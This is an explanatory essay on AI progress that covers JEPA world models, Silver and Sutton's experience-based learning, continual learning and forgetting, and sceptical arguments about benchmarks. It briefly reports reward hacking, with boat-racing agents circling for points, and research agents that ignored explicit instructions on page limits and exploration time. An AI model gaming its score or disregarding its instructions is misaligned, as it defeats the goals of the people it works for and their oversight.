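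Robots from the LLM companies have meanwhile reached factories. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. These tasks differ too much from V-JEPA 2's for a direct comparison, and V-JEPA 2 had no training on the tasks it attempted. But the result weakens the argument that useful robots will require an alternative to the Gemini approach.

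### AMI Labs and the work of 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his company AMI Labs announced $1.03 billion in funding in March 2026. The company then had no product or research results of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told investors and the press to expect fundamental research first. LeCun's best-documented results from 2026 are papers he wrote with university colleagues.

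*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, March 2026) presents a JEPA with only 15 million weights that one graphics chip can train from raw pixels in a few hours. To prevent collapse, training pushes the embeddings toward a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a method that replaces several more fragile techniques. The model plans up to 48 times faster than world models based on large pretrained networks and performs about as well on a range of simulated control tasks. These results improve simplicity and speed more than what a robot can do.

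Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes two papers that followed in May. One proves that, under certain conditions, a JEPA of this type recovers the true variables behind its input, such as an object's position and speed. Planning with the embeddings then gives the same actions as planning with the true variables. One condition is that the training data must cover the possible states evenly. In a simulated arm with two joints, the embeddings captured about 95% of the variation in the joint angles when the data met this condition, but never more than half when the data came from an agent pursuing a goal. This is a practical problem, because most recordings of people and robots show them pursuing goals. The other paper reports that current models were brittle when tested.

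Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...* that LeCun and his colleague Randall Balestriero published a study in late October claiming that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. If other groups confirm this, it will be good evidence that JEPA is the more efficient way to learn about physical scenes, but it would not show that the small model could do an LLM's other tasks.

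These systems are tiny compared with LLMs. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which would put them at the stage language models had reached in 2019. Catching up will take far more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, and startups are already paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. Triggs (2026) explains in *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?* that a JEPA predicts something different from an LLM but still needs plenty of data.

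Scaling up V-JEPA 2 has so far brought steady, moderate gains. Training on eleven times as many videos raised its average score on six recognition tests by 1.0 point, an encoder more than three times as large added 1.5, and longer training added 0.8. Using longer, higher-resolution clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points. None of these gains looks like a sudden jump, but the tests measure recognition rather than planning, and the largest encoder was still small.

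Researchers often combine JEPAs with LLMs. LeCun calls LLMs a dead end, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, but his own colleagues are among those who combine the two. Assran and colleagues attached V-JEPA 2's encoder to an LLM and got the best results of any 8-billion-weight system on several tests of answering questions about video. They also suggest connecting the planner to a language model so that people can state goals in words. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes a system that feeds JEPA embeddings into an existing robot model that handles images and language. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) combines a JEPA with symbolic planning, the kind of hybrid that Gary Marcus favours. If JEPA succeeds, its first large effect may well be as a component of systems that also contain an LLM.

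### Do language models already contain world models?

In a speech in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that LLMs do well in programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. As evidence, he cited how much faster teenagers learn to drive than machines do. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported the speech, citing The Korea Herald.

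Predicting text well may require a model of whatever the text describes. The best-known evidence is a 2022 study in which researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They found that the network's internal activity represented the state of the board and that it used this representation to choose moves. So predicting the next item in a sequence can produce a world model, at least of a small world with exact rules.

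A later study, also described by Transformer, found a less reassuring result for New York City. Researchers trained transformers on driving directions until the models predicted each turn almost perfectly, but the map implied by their internal representations contained nonsensical routes and physically impossible connections. This matters for planning because a planner has to predict the results of unusual actions, where a bad map is most likely to cause errors.

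The two findings are compatible. In Othello, the legal moves depend on the whole board, so a network can hardly predict them without tracking it. Most of a route through a city follows familiar streets, and a network could predict those turns with only a partial map. The New York result also resembles the one from LeCun's simulated arm. Driving directions, like the arm's poorer data, record behaviour aimed at a goal, which leaves many states unvisited. Neither the Othello study nor the New York study tested a leading commercial LLM, and neither shows that a JEPA trained on the same directions would learn a better map. Narrow data seem able to harm both kinds of model, so changing the architecture may not be enough.

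### Learning from experience without human data

In a 2025 paper on what they call the "Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton argued that systems built on human knowledge are limited by it, and that agents should instead learn mainly from the results of their own actions. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes their proposal, in which agents adapt over months or years and use world models to predict what their actions will do. Silver and Sutton expect the experience such agents generate to far outgrow the supply of human data, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. In an interview cited by Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a remarkable shortcut, and self-taught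 systems to a renewable source.

Their precedent is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program from 2017 whose development Silver led. AlphaZero began with the rules of a game and a network that played at random. At each turn, the network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search program used these estimates to look ahead and choose a better move. After each game, training adjusted the network's suggestions toward the moves the search had chosen, and its estimates toward the actual result. The improved network made the next search stronger. Because AlphaZero played both sides, its opponent was always at its own level. The same algorithm, trained separately on each game, beat the strongest specialised programs at chess, shogi and Go. A successor, MuZero, mastered these games without being given the rules, by learning its own model of what each move would lead to.

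Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to extend this approach beyond games. It raised more than $1 billion in April 2026 and had no product when Transformer reported on it. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply the chips for its reinforcement-learning "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). By September investors valued it at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep*). Silver intends his systems as an alternative to LLMs rather than an addition, although he has also said that generative language models will do well without him.

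### Why success in games may not carry over

A learning system can practise quickly on a game. If each computer plays one game a second, a thousand computers play 86 million games a day. A month-long business project produces one result, and nobody can restart the market to try a different decision. MuZero was not given the rules, but it still needed a working game to practise on.

A game also has an agreed score, but most work does not. In an early experiment at OpenAI, agents in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. In a game, changing the score can fix such a mistake. It is much harder to write down a score for running a hospital well, and an agent that learns by trial and error will exploit whatever the score leaves out. Even when the outcome is clear, it may be hard to tell which of several thousand earlier decisions led to it.

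Starting from random behaviour is another problem. Some chess games between random players end in checkmate, so a system learning chess has some wins to learn from at the start. But if a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each from ten options, random behaviour succeeds once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, so the agent would have no rewards to learn from. Pretraining on human text gives LLMs some early successes when they train on verifiable rewards, but a system without human data needs another way to get them.

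Silver and Sutton's answer relies on world models. An agent could practise inside a learned simulation, as MuZero did, and choose intermediate goals that provide rewards along the way. But the simulation has to be accurate about actions nobody has tried, or the agent will learn plans that work only in the simulation. Ineffable's planned applications include robotics and electricity grids, according to Folha de Pernambuco. Engineers can simulate a grid fairly well and measure how it performs, so these fields are closer to games than management or law are. Success there would show that the method works outside games, but its value for open-ended work would remain uncertain.

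An OpenAI LLM with general training in reasoning disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which is evidence against the strongest form of Silver's claim, that human data keeps LLMs from discovering anything new. Silver could reply that such models improved by practising on problems with checkable answers, which is learning from experience. AlphaProof, to which he contributed, learned from human text and proofs before it practised on its own. So learning from experience already adds a lot to LLMs. Silver also claims that removing the human data would produce something better, which has strong support from board games but very little from anywhere else.

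### What frozen weights prevent

A person who starts a new job gets better at it over several months. An LLM can improve within a session, but its weights don't change, so it starts the next session where it started the first. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) noticed this when using LLMs to edit podcast transcripts and draft essays. After he had rewritten a few paragraphs himself, the model began to make good suggestions, but by the next session it had lost what it had learned about his style. The usual remedy is to write better instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on what went wrong, which wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the notes became.

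A system can keep what it learns in three places:

| Where the lesson is stored | How the system uses it later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context, the text in front of the model | The model rereads it at every step | Limited length, and lost when the session ends |
| External notes or a database | Software saves text and loads relevant parts later | Keeps only what fits into words, and may load the wrong part |
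| The model's weights | Further training changes how the model responds | Can erase earlier skills |

Developers often combine the first two. Patel found that after summarising a long session, Claude Code would often undo improvements they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reasons for them. *DYNA* (2026) stores new information in a graph of linked facts outside the model. The weights never change, so the model keeps its original skills, but a graph of facts is unlikely to hold the kind of skill a saxophonist learns.

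### Why new training erases old skills

Changing the weights is the closest equivalent to what people do, but it causes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while learning new ones. Suppose an old task requires weights a and b to add up to 2, and both are 1. A new task requires a to be 4. The new examples provide no reason to change b, so training moves a to 4 and leaves b at 1. The sum is now 5, so the network can no longer do the old task, although a = 4 and b = −2 would have satisfied both. Forgetting can therefore happen even when the network has room for both tasks, because ordinary training uses no information about the old task while the network learns the new one.

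One remedy for forgetting, replay, mixes old examples into the new training, but outsiders rarely have a model's original data. Another penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. More recent methods try to locate the damage. Weight matrices amplify some patterns in their input much more than others, and *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, mostly changes how the network handles the strongest patterns. Reinforcement learning largely leaves that handling unchanged, which would explain why it causes less forgetting. The paper's method, Subspace Tuning, confines every update to the weakest patterns. Models still learned the new task well with as much as 99% of the patterns protected, and forgetting almost disappeared in the larger models tested.

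*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to words missing from the new text. Each training step slightly lowers the probability of every word that did not appear, and a common training algorithm magnifies these small, steady pushes into full-sized changes. Correcting this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. Repairing the weights afterwards recovered less than 5%.

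A language model may retain some knowledge it appears to have forgotten. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models one fact after another and found that a model could stop answering a question correctly while still giving the right answer a raised probability. It also found that models used a new fact more flexibly after seeing it in varied examples than after seeing the same wording repeatedly.

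*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) is the broadest comparison, testing eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. Backward transfer, the usual measure of forgetting, is the average change in score on the earlier tasks from the end of each task's own training to the end of the whole sequence. If one task falls from 70% to 50% and another from 60% to 58%, backward transfer is (−20 − 2)/2, or −11 points.

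GEPA, a 2025 method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, caused the most forgetting, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. The model's score on financial questions rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly all the way back once GEPA rewrote the instructions for biology. The only method to finish all three tasks at or above the original model's scores was a form of self-distillation, in which training on each new task also pulls the model toward its own earlier answers.

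That same caution made self-distillation slow to replace outdated facts in a second experiment, where the methods had to learn 500 facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning adapted best but was sensitive to errors in the reward. A model learning on the job would have to keep its skills while updating its knowledge, and none of the eight methods was best at both. In a third experiment, a model's own earlier actions changed the web applications it worked in. Two methods of learning from experience, one that keeps a written playbook and one that updates the weights, both beat the unmodified model, but success still declined as the series of tasks grew longer.

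These experiments are all small. Learning 500 examples in each of three subjects involves far less learning than six months in a job, and the largest model named in them has 12 billion weights. The results on forgetting are encouraging, especially if larger models do forget less. But a model that forgets nothing may still learn slowly, and Patel's complaint is mainly that models learn little from a few corrections.

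### Patel's case for a discontinuity

Patel argues that human workers are valuable mostly because they can learn on the job, more than because of their raw intelligence. A model with that ability would be useful in far more jobs, so companies would deploy many copies. The copies could merge what they had learned, which people cannot do. If 10,000 copies each worked an eight-hour day, they would gain 80,000 hours of experience, about 40 working years, in one day. In effect, one AI would be learning every job at once, and Patel thinks it might soon become superintelligent without any further improvement in algorithms. In June 2025 he gave a 50% chance that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032.

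He expects continual learning itself to arrive gradually, with a poor early version before a good one, because companies want to release improvements quickly. A commenter on the essay who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* made a similar point. In that scenario, developers add new training based on real work every week, then every day, until a more elegant method replaces this. The commenter expected flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028, because AI systems that write code better than people would speed up the research.

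Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also replied to Patel. He thinks the gap between how models and people learn is a matter of degree. People learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He added that learning was often not the main obstacle. In software engineering, the models of mid-2025 failed at tasks that a person could do in three hours, which is too short for learning on the job to matter much.

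How fast the pooled system would improve depends on how much computing it needs to learn. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a lifetime and that large training runs would soon use 10<sup>27</sup>. A model that learned as efficiently as a brain could fit about 3,300 lifetimes of learning into one such run, and he thinks the result would be vastly superhuman. If the model needed 1,000 times as much computing to learn the same things, the run would fit about three lifetimes.

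Pooling may also yield less than the total hours suggest. Ten thousand copies doing similar work would learn many of the same lessons. Some lessons would conflict, since one client wants fast cuts in a video and another slow ones. Many firms would also refuse to let a model carry what it learned from them to a competitor. Copies can already share written notes, but notes lose much of the tacit knowledge Patel cares about. Training all the copies' experience into one set of weights would preserve more of it, but would have to overcome forgetting on a much larger scale than in any of the experiments above.

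Continual learning would most likely build on LLMs. Every method in the Qwen comparison starts from a pretrained language model, and Greenblatt thinks better use of context is a plausible route. But Patel sees no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models, and some researchers want a new design. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation and regards continual learning as one of the last missing pieces, according to The Decoder.

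Whichever route works, Patel's jump would mainly be a rise in the rate of progress. A model that can learn on the job might score no higher at release than a frozen one, but the gap between them would grow as both were used. Most current benchmarks test a model just after training, so they could miss the change for months. A better test would give both models the same job and compare their work in the first week with their work after half a year.

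## Does fast improvement in language models show progress toward general capability?

A benchmark can miss a new ability to learn, and its scores can also rise without one. Sceptics think this explains much of the recent progress in LLMs. Developers release new models every few months and scores keep rising, but the sceptics doubt that this brings AGI closer. Their argument runs as follows:

1. New releases mainly raise scores on tasks that a program can grade and that developers can train for.
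2. General capability is the ability to learn new tasks from little experience.
3. Training can raise those scores without improving that ability.
4. Therefore, rising scores do not show that LLMs are getting closer to general capability.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The definition of general capability in this argument is the one behind François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, as opposed to how skilled it already is. Developers can reach a high score on almost any fixed task if they supply enough training data or write enough rules, so the score reveals little about how well the system learns. Invented numbers for two systems show the difference:

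| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples per task | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Average score on ten trained tasks | 90 | 60 |
| Score on a new task after 100 examples | 10 | 60 |

System A would rank first on a leaderboard for the ten trained tasks, but Chollet would rank System B first. System A's developer could collect a million examples of the new task and raise its score on that task to 90 too. System A would then have eleven skills, but it would be no better at learning new ones.

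Chollet also gives a mathematical definition. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over a set of tasks, of

G / (P + E)

where G is how far the task requires the system to go beyond what it has met before, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the relevant information it needed from experience to reach a given level of skill. An LLM's pretraining could count as starting knowledge or as experience, but either way it makes the bottom of the fraction larger. A model that picks up a new task from three examples therefore earns little credit if its pretraining covered similar tasks.

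Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalisation. A system with local generalisation can handle new examples of a familiar task, such as new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of activity, including situations the developers did not foresee, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet thought only humans, and possibly some other species, were capable of it. He wanted tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen, because developers who know the tasks can build their own solutions into the system.

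*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. The choice of definition matters a great deal for forecasting. If AGI means matching people across nearly all intellectual work, a system could in principle qualify by learning every job slowly and at great expense. Yarrow Bouchard rules this out in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, by requiring AGI to learn from as few examples as a person needs. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Bouchard adds that a large set of skills learned inefficiently isn't general intelligence.

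The second premise is automatically true under Bouchard's definition, but under the broader one it is a factual claim that nobody can do most intellectual work without learning quickly. That claim is plausible, since people in most jobs keep facing new problems, but it is unclear how many of those problems differ much from ones that somebody has already solved and recorded.

### The first-step fallacy

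A similar argument is much older than LLMs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in real intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress toward it. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists this belief first among the fallacies in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Her examples include praise for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and for GPT-3 as steps toward more general AI.

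Developers built today's leading systems by extending the approach behind GPT-3, while Deep Blue's chess methods contributed little to them. Nobody could have known this in 2021 from GPT-3's scores alone, which supports Mitchell's point. But language models may still be progressing toward general capability, even if their fast improvement is unreliable evidence of it. The monkey comparison also assumes that no tree can grow anywhere near the moon, whereas people disagree about whether the method behind LLMs has a similar limit.

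### Whether developers choose benchmarks that LLMs can do

Bouchard gives two reasons to think benchmarks overstate LLMs' capabilities. Benchmark makers mostly want to compare models with one another, so they have little reason to build a test on which every model stays near 0%. They also usually need software to grade answers, and software can't grade much of the work people do in intellectual jobs.

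The claim about near-zero scores was already doubtful in 2025 and is weaker now. Test designers have deliberately built benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, that the leading models almost completely failed at first. Bouchard suggested tasks that LLMs would fail, including producing a new scientific or theoretical insight and playing an unfamiliar video game. OpenAI's models have since proved new theorems, and GPT-6 Astra has played ARC-AGI-3's hidden games about as efficiently as people. The ARC-AGI-3 result still doesn't meet Chollet's strict standard, which requires a test whose format is new to the developers, because OpenAI had access to the benchmark's public games.

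The point about grading has held up much better, since software scores ARC-AGI-3 and the main mathematics and coding benchmarks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed earlier evaluations of automated AI research and found that most had the agent improve a fixed measure that a program could score. Such tests leave out choosing a research question and deciding to abandon an approach that isn't working.

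### Whether developers patch gaps one at a time

Bouchard also repeats Chollet's claim that AI companies pay large workforces to write training examples for the specific problems their models get wrong. These examples would make a model look more intelligent without making it more general. Thane Ruthenis made a stronger version of the argument in his March 2025 essay *A Bear Case*. In his view, an LLM can solve only problems whose solutions were in its training data and problems very similar to those. LLMs seem to generalise further only because people don't know what the training data contained.

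Outsiders can't inspect a model's training data, but they can test the model on problems that nobody had solved when it was trained. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such a test. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, picked 68 of the 652 that remained open in August 2026. He chose them for difficulty and interest, and a human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof that passed a checker in Lean. It could use mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but not the internet.

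Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, including the official run, the results were:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
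| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The remaining 63 | 0 of 172 | |

No company could have given its model the answers to these problems, because nobody had them. Ruthenis could reply that the five solutions were close to known ones. But if "close" includes publishable results on problems that specialists had left open, his view no longer implies that LLMs are limited to familiar work.

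The table does fit his expectation that competence would be very uneven, since Astra solved two problems on every attempt and never solved most of the others. However, Astra averaged fewer than three attempts at each unsolved problem. If it could solve a problem once in ten attempts, three attempts would all fail 73% of the time, so it might have solved some of the 63 unsolved problems with more attempts. Having to use Lean also made the test harder. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary language, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a deep result that the Lean library lacked.

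By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. This total isn't comparable with Astra's two, because it includes solutions by anyone at any cost. But a quarter of the problems, which were chosen for their difficulty, were solved within three months. That is hard to explain if LLMs can only repeat what they have seen.

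This evidence doesn't refute Chollet's version of the argument, which accepts that a system can become extremely skilled in a subject through enormous experience. LLMs have trained on far more mathematics than any person could study. AI systems had to generalise a long way within mathematics to reach the 17 solutions, but the results don't show how quickly they could learn other subjects.

Someone also had to choose the problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a report that two models already on sale could prove one of Astra's ten August results in an ordinary chat once people knew to ask. Mowshowitz thinks the barrier is often just asking the right question. If so, existing models may be able to prove more than their record suggests, but their ability to find promising questions remains largely untested.

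### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions that no program could grade. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that LLMs adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that predicts from tables of data receives data unlike its training examples. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's research question, $3,000 of API credit, additional computing for experiments, and six days, including an extension. One of each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's version as a conference submission.

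Both reviewers rejected the papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They had also reviewed the literature and produced complete papers. The original authors noticed that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own.

The agents made poor decisions about what to do with those hypotheses. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them within ten hours, and then spent days on weaker ones. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both left more than half of their API budget unspent. Their AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, identified many of the faults the human experts later found. But the agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the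 research.

This is good evidence that these models' engineering skill had advanced further than their research judgment, but two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, so the choice of model or harness probably doesn't fully explain the failures. They had not yet tested Astra. The original authors had also spent months on their questions, so the agents' failure does not show that a person would have done better in six days.

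The AI reviewer's performance suggests one way the gap could close. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their judgments as a reward in reinforcement learning to train models to do research. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much AI development depends on open-ended research and how much is a search for better scores on fixed measures. If most of it is a search for better scores, agents could speed up AI progress considerably while still failing tests like this one.

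### More code, but few more releases

Field studies of programmers test whether high scores carry over to ordinary work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), they compare each developer with a similar one from a year earlier. The combined effect of all three generations shrank at each later stage of production:

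| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

They also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may have had trouble finding them, and the data don't show which.

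At first sight, this looks like proof that improvements in coding are shallow. But someone still has to review the code, decide what to build and release it, so the people doing this limit the gain. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This is low, so extra code is a poor substitute for the people who handle it next. Suppose one stage of production combines an amount of code X with human effort H, with equal weights and both starting at 1. At that elasticity, output is

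Y = (½X<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

In this example, if H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21% and unlimited code raises it by only 26%, so even a perfect code-writing model would increase releases only modestly. The study is therefore weak evidence that models lack ability, and better evidence against optimists who treat a gain in coding as an equal gain in finished work.

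A study of a single company found a larger gain, but it came slowly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double output per engineer within a year. The firm measured output by merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that someone has approved for inclusion. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, kept growing with use, and had nearly doubled by April 2026. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Developers reversed changes at about the same rate as before, so there was no obvious collapse in quality.

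Two other findings bear on the sceptical argument. The gain was largest in newer projects and barely present in old ones, which would fit with AI doing best on familiar kinds of code, though there could be other reasons. The researchers also could not separate the effects of three successive Claude models, although many programmers regarded the later two as major advances. Their data did not record which model each person used, so they could have missed a real difference.

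Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did. If software can take over later stages of production without lowering quality, the bottleneck will ease and the number of releases should rise faster. If it still doesn't rise, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

### How past predictions have done

Several forecasters have graded their own predictions. Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, including that agents would not become reliable. The AI Futures Project has compared its scenario, *AI 2027*, with actual events. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), from the blog Planned Obsolescence, revisits forecasts that the blog's author made in January 2026. The table also includes grades for Bouchard, Ruthenis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

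| Prediction | Source | Grade so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will not improve rapidly | Bouchard, October 2025 | Wrong |
| AGI before the end of 2032 has a chance below 0.1% | Bouchard, October 2025 | Too early to grade |
| RL will not carry over far beyond tasks that are easy to check | Ruthenis, March 2025 | Unsettled, with some support |
| Reports of AI systems innovating alone will prove misleading | Ruthenis, March 2025 | Partly right in 2025, wrong in 2026 |
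| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Marcus, around the end of 2025 | Too early to grade |
| AI will write 90% of code by September 2025 | Amodei, March 2025 | Wrong on the date |
| How much AI speeds up its users in early 2025 | AI Futures Project, 2025 | Too high |
| The longest software task AI can do in 2026 | Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | Too low by early March |

Bouchard expected agents to improve slowly because no collection of recorded computer work was as large as the supply of books and web pages. Developers got around this shortage with reinforcement learning. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI tools were responsible for about 90% of pull requests by April 2026. The agents in Kirgis's study worked for days with little help, although they ignored explicit instructions about page limits and how long to explore. So Bouchard was wrong about the speed of improvement, but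 Marcus's complaint about reliability still has some merit.

Ruthenis's forecast about innovation held up at first. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions already in the literature. Epoch's test is much harder to dismiss, because Epoch fixed the list of problems in advance and reported the failures. Ruthenis did not expect longer reasoning to solve mathematics, and wrote that his other predictions might not hold if it did. Longer reasoning hasn't solved mathematics, since most of the 68 problems remain open, but that outcome looks much more plausible than it did when he wrote.

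Another of his predictions is hard to grade. He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 gained about 12 points over GPT-4.5 in six months, while GPT-4.5 had gained about 11 points over GPT-4 in two years. But he had also predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps", so no benchmark result could count against him. A sceptic who rejects benchmark scores as evidence needs to say what else would prove the view wrong.

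Amodei's figure of 90% was wrong for programmers in general. Even the enthusiastic company in He's study reached it about seven months late, and its share was measured in pull requests rather than lines of code. AI Futures published *AI 2027* before METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19%. According to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the speed-up from AI was, by AI Futures' own estimate, only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted by that point, while revenue at the leading AI companies was 80% of the predicted level. Marcus notes that Elon Musk and others expected AGI by the end of 2025, and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* now lists Musk's date as the end of 2026.

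The sceptics were most clearly wrong about skills that developers could check and train, while the optimists mostly overestimated how quickly those skills would change real work. The same pattern appeared when Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their co-authors before the experiment. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents did not. The group's median estimate was a 30% chance of a weak accept or better, and both papers fell well short of a weak accept.

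### How much rising scores should change a forecast

The sceptical argument is valid. If training can raise scores without improving a model's ability to learn, then scores alone can't show whether that ability has improved. But to conclude that LLMs will fail to reach AGI, a sceptic needs separate evidence of a limit, such as repeated failure to learn new kinds of work despite better training.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that improving LLMs will lead to AGI. Rising benchmark scores might be 95% likely if that is true and 80% likely even if it is false, because developers train for the tests. Seeing scores rise should then move the forecaster only from 50% to 54%, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54. A good result on a test that developers could not train for might be 60% likely if improving LLMs will lead to AGI and 15% likely if it won't, which would raise the estimate from 50%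 to 80%.

The Erdős results belong somewhere between these cases, because developers could train heavily on mathematics but not on the solutions themselves. The two rejected research papers count against LLMs for similar reasons, though so small a sample shouldn't change a forecast much. Neither result justifies Bouchard's figure of less than one in 1,000. To be that confident, she would need to rule out both that the range of what LLMs can do will keep widening and that a new method will mature within seven years. Her reasons for distrusting benchmarks don't rule out either possibility.

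### Tests of the argument itself

The most direct test would measure learning instead of skill. Researchers would invent a task that neither the model nor its developer had seen, then record the model's performance after 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. They would give people the same task, and repeat the test with new tasks for each generation of models. If one generation needed 10,000 examples to match a competent person, the next 1,000 and the next 100, LLMs would be getting better at learning. If the number stayed at 10,000 while benchmark scores rose, the sceptics would be right that higher scores don't show a greater ability to learn.

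To test whether skill in one field carries over to others, developers could apply reinforcement learning (RL) only to mathematics and programming, then test the model on legal analysis and management before training it further in those fields. If its scores rose by 30 points in mathematics but only 3 in law, very little would have carried over. Outsiders can try this with small open models, but only the largest companies can find out whether more RL changes the result.

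Kirgis and colleagues' method would be much more informative if it used dozens of unpublished papers from different fields. Organisers could mix human and AI submissions and ask experts other than the original authors to grade them, so that the graders would not know which were which. Including good papers would also show whether AI reviewers can recognise sound research or just reject everything. If they can recognise it, developers could start training models directly on research judgment, and fewer tasks would need human graders.

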